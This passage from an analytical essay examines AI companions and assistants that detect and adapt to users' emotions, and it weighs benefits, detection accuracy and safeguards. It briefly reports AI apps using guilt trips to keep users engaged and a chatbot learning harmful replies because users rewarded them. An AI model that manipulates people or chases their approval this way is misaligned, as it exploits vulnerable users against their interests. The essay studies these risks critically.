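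The study doesn't show whether the apps learned these replies from users' behaviour or their designers built them in. An emotion recogniser might help by distinguishing users' angry replies from cheerful ones, provided the company penalised the app for provoking anger. It could also help the app choose the guilt trip that works best on each person.

### Assistants that respond to detected emotion

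Voice assistants can now process speech directly instead of working from a transcript, so they could in principle adapt to a user's tone. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) used synthetic voices to read the same questions neutrally or with mild frustration, then asked eight models which tone they detected. When the words were neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated recordings as frustrated. Human listeners judged excerpts correctly 65.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Seven of the models recognised strongly acted anger in most clips, and all eight often recognised frustration when the wording expressed it.

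A system that learned from such labels would treat a mildly irritated user as neutral and keep doing whatever irritated them until they complained in words or shouted. This may change soon, because the two models whose internals the team could examine contained some information about the frustrated tone.

In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 talked to a small humanoid robot that was trying to evoke a particular emotion. People often looked serious while feeling good, which the team calls a "poker face" effect. Analysing their words was much more reliable than analysing their faces. A robot learning from their faces would have scored some enjoyable conversations as failures.

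*Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts its words and tone to the user's emotion. It can infer the emotion from speech, or receive values for valence and arousal from a face camera, body sensors or the user's own setting. Human judges rated its replies 3.86 on average for emotional fit, compared with 3.32 for the best of six rivals. The training conversations were synthetic, and the ten people in the live camera test acted the emotions. Nobody tested whether users were better off after talking to it.

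Companies are already building these systems without such tests. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a news report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 from the World AI Conference in July, describes an AI tutor that uses a student's mood and its memory of earlier lessons to decide what to say and how fast to teach. The reporter found that background noise and people's passing expressions still made emotion recognition unreliable.

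The main studies differ in which parts of the loop they include.

| Source | Users | Emotion recognition | Learning from reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | None | No | In theory |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Real | No | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | None (test prompts) | No | No |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Simulated in the apps, real in the experiments | No | Not tested |
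| Kirk and colleagues | Real | No | No |
| Dragut and colleagues | Real | Yes | No |

None of these studies combines real users, emotion recognition and learning from reactions. The survey *Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022) describes a robot that comes closer, because it learned to increase a child's engagement and valence during a game. The survey warns that this may go wrong with autistic children. We therefore have to infer the danger of combining all three, and most of the potential benefit, from evidence about the separate parts.

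### The case for adapting

A system that ignores emotion can also do harm, for example by teaching at the same pace when a pupil looks lost, or by being cheerful with a user on the day of a funeral.

Some trials show benefits from companions and personalised robots. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, partly because people felt heard. In a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019) reports on 17 children who used a robot at home for a month. The robot adjusted its feedback and the difficulty of its games to each child, and all 17 improved at the skills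 it taught.

The benefits of companionship may not last. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which lonely people turned to an AI companion for relief, but long use could deepen their disconnection from others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. None of the successful trials compared a system that adapts to detected emotion with the same system without that ability. The home robot, for example, adapted to how the children learned.

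Nora's figures show what such a comparison might find. Suppose she is low 20% of the time. An app that always challenges her would please her 54% of the time. One that always knew her mood, and comforted her only when she was low, would reach 62%. If it identifies her mood correctly with probability a, whichever mood she is in, its success rate is

success = 38% + 24% × a

This exceeds 54% only if a is more than two-thirds. If Nora were low just 10% of the time, the app would have to be right 82% of the time. Adapting to mood can therefore be worse than ignoring it unless detection is fairly good. Models that predict mood from phones and watches have barely done better than guessing the person's average mood every time.

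### Safeguards

The simplest way to keep the app from fixing on one mood is to keep experimenting. If it gave Nora the reply with the lower estimate one time in ten, it would collect new data on how she reacts to challenge and could be expected to switch after about 170 replies. At ten replies a day, that takes two and a half weeks, by which time she may be low again. While she is low, the experiments would also give her about four fewer pleasing replies in every hundred, and a badly timed challenge could hurt her, so the app should stop experimenting if she seems to be in danger.

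Experimenting doesn't address the other two failures and can make them worse. The chatbot studied by Williams and colleagues found harmful replies by producing random variations and keeping those that users rewarded.

Resetting the estimates would be faster. If the app discarded its data once Nora had recovered, then tried each kind of reply 20 times, it would pick challenge about nine times out of ten. But someone has to decide when to reset, and users may experience a sudden change in a companion as a loss. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said of her AI companion, "I don't know what changed between us". De Freitas and colleagues mention users who reacted with something like grief when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. It would be kinder to reset only the estimates and keep the names, shared jokes and manner the user is attached to. A reset also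 can't undo a system's effect on the user, so Bob would ask for conspiracy theories again.

Users could catch some mistakes if they could see and edit their profiles. If Nora read "prefers comfort, based on 40 replies in early March", she would remember that March was a bad month and could delete the entry. An assistant like *Sympatheia* could also let her set her mood herself, which would avoid the recogniser's mistakes. But users can correct only the problems they recognise. The people who gave a thumbs-up to advice they might later regret would probably have approved of a profile that said they liked it.

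A visible profile also shows users how much the system has kept. People in the study by Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots a lot, and their average comfort with disclosing personal information was 68 out of 100. In the first week, those who discussed emotional topics were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week they were 9 points more comfortable. Several years of dated mood records could reveal depression or a failing marriage to an employer, an insurer or a thief. They could also help the system find when a user is easiest to influence.

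Much of this record is unnecessary. To choose between comfort and challenge, the app needs to store only how many times it has tried each and how many times each has worked. It can update these counts on Nora's phone and delete the recordings the same day. Storing less does mean the app has to relearn more. Separate counts for low and normal periods would save it from starting again each time her mood changed, but even those would show that she has low periods.

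None of this changes the system's goal. To change it, Nora could decide while she is well what the app should do when she is low. She might ask it to comfort her for the first few days and then to ask whether she has seen her friends. The app's reward would depend on whether it followed the plan and whether she later judged that it had helped, not on her smiles.

Nora can also be wrong when she is calm. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later orders it to help her buy some. They don't think there is a general rule for deciding which instruction the assistant should follow. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them at the start. Nora's plan should therefore expire after a few months unless she renews it, and she should be able to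 stop the app at any time.

One of their eight objectives offers a cautious test for cases where a person's different selves disagree. The system may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In several of their examples, only doing nothing passes this test. A tutor that did nothing would be of little use, but doing nothing is the right response when someone says goodbye to a companion app.
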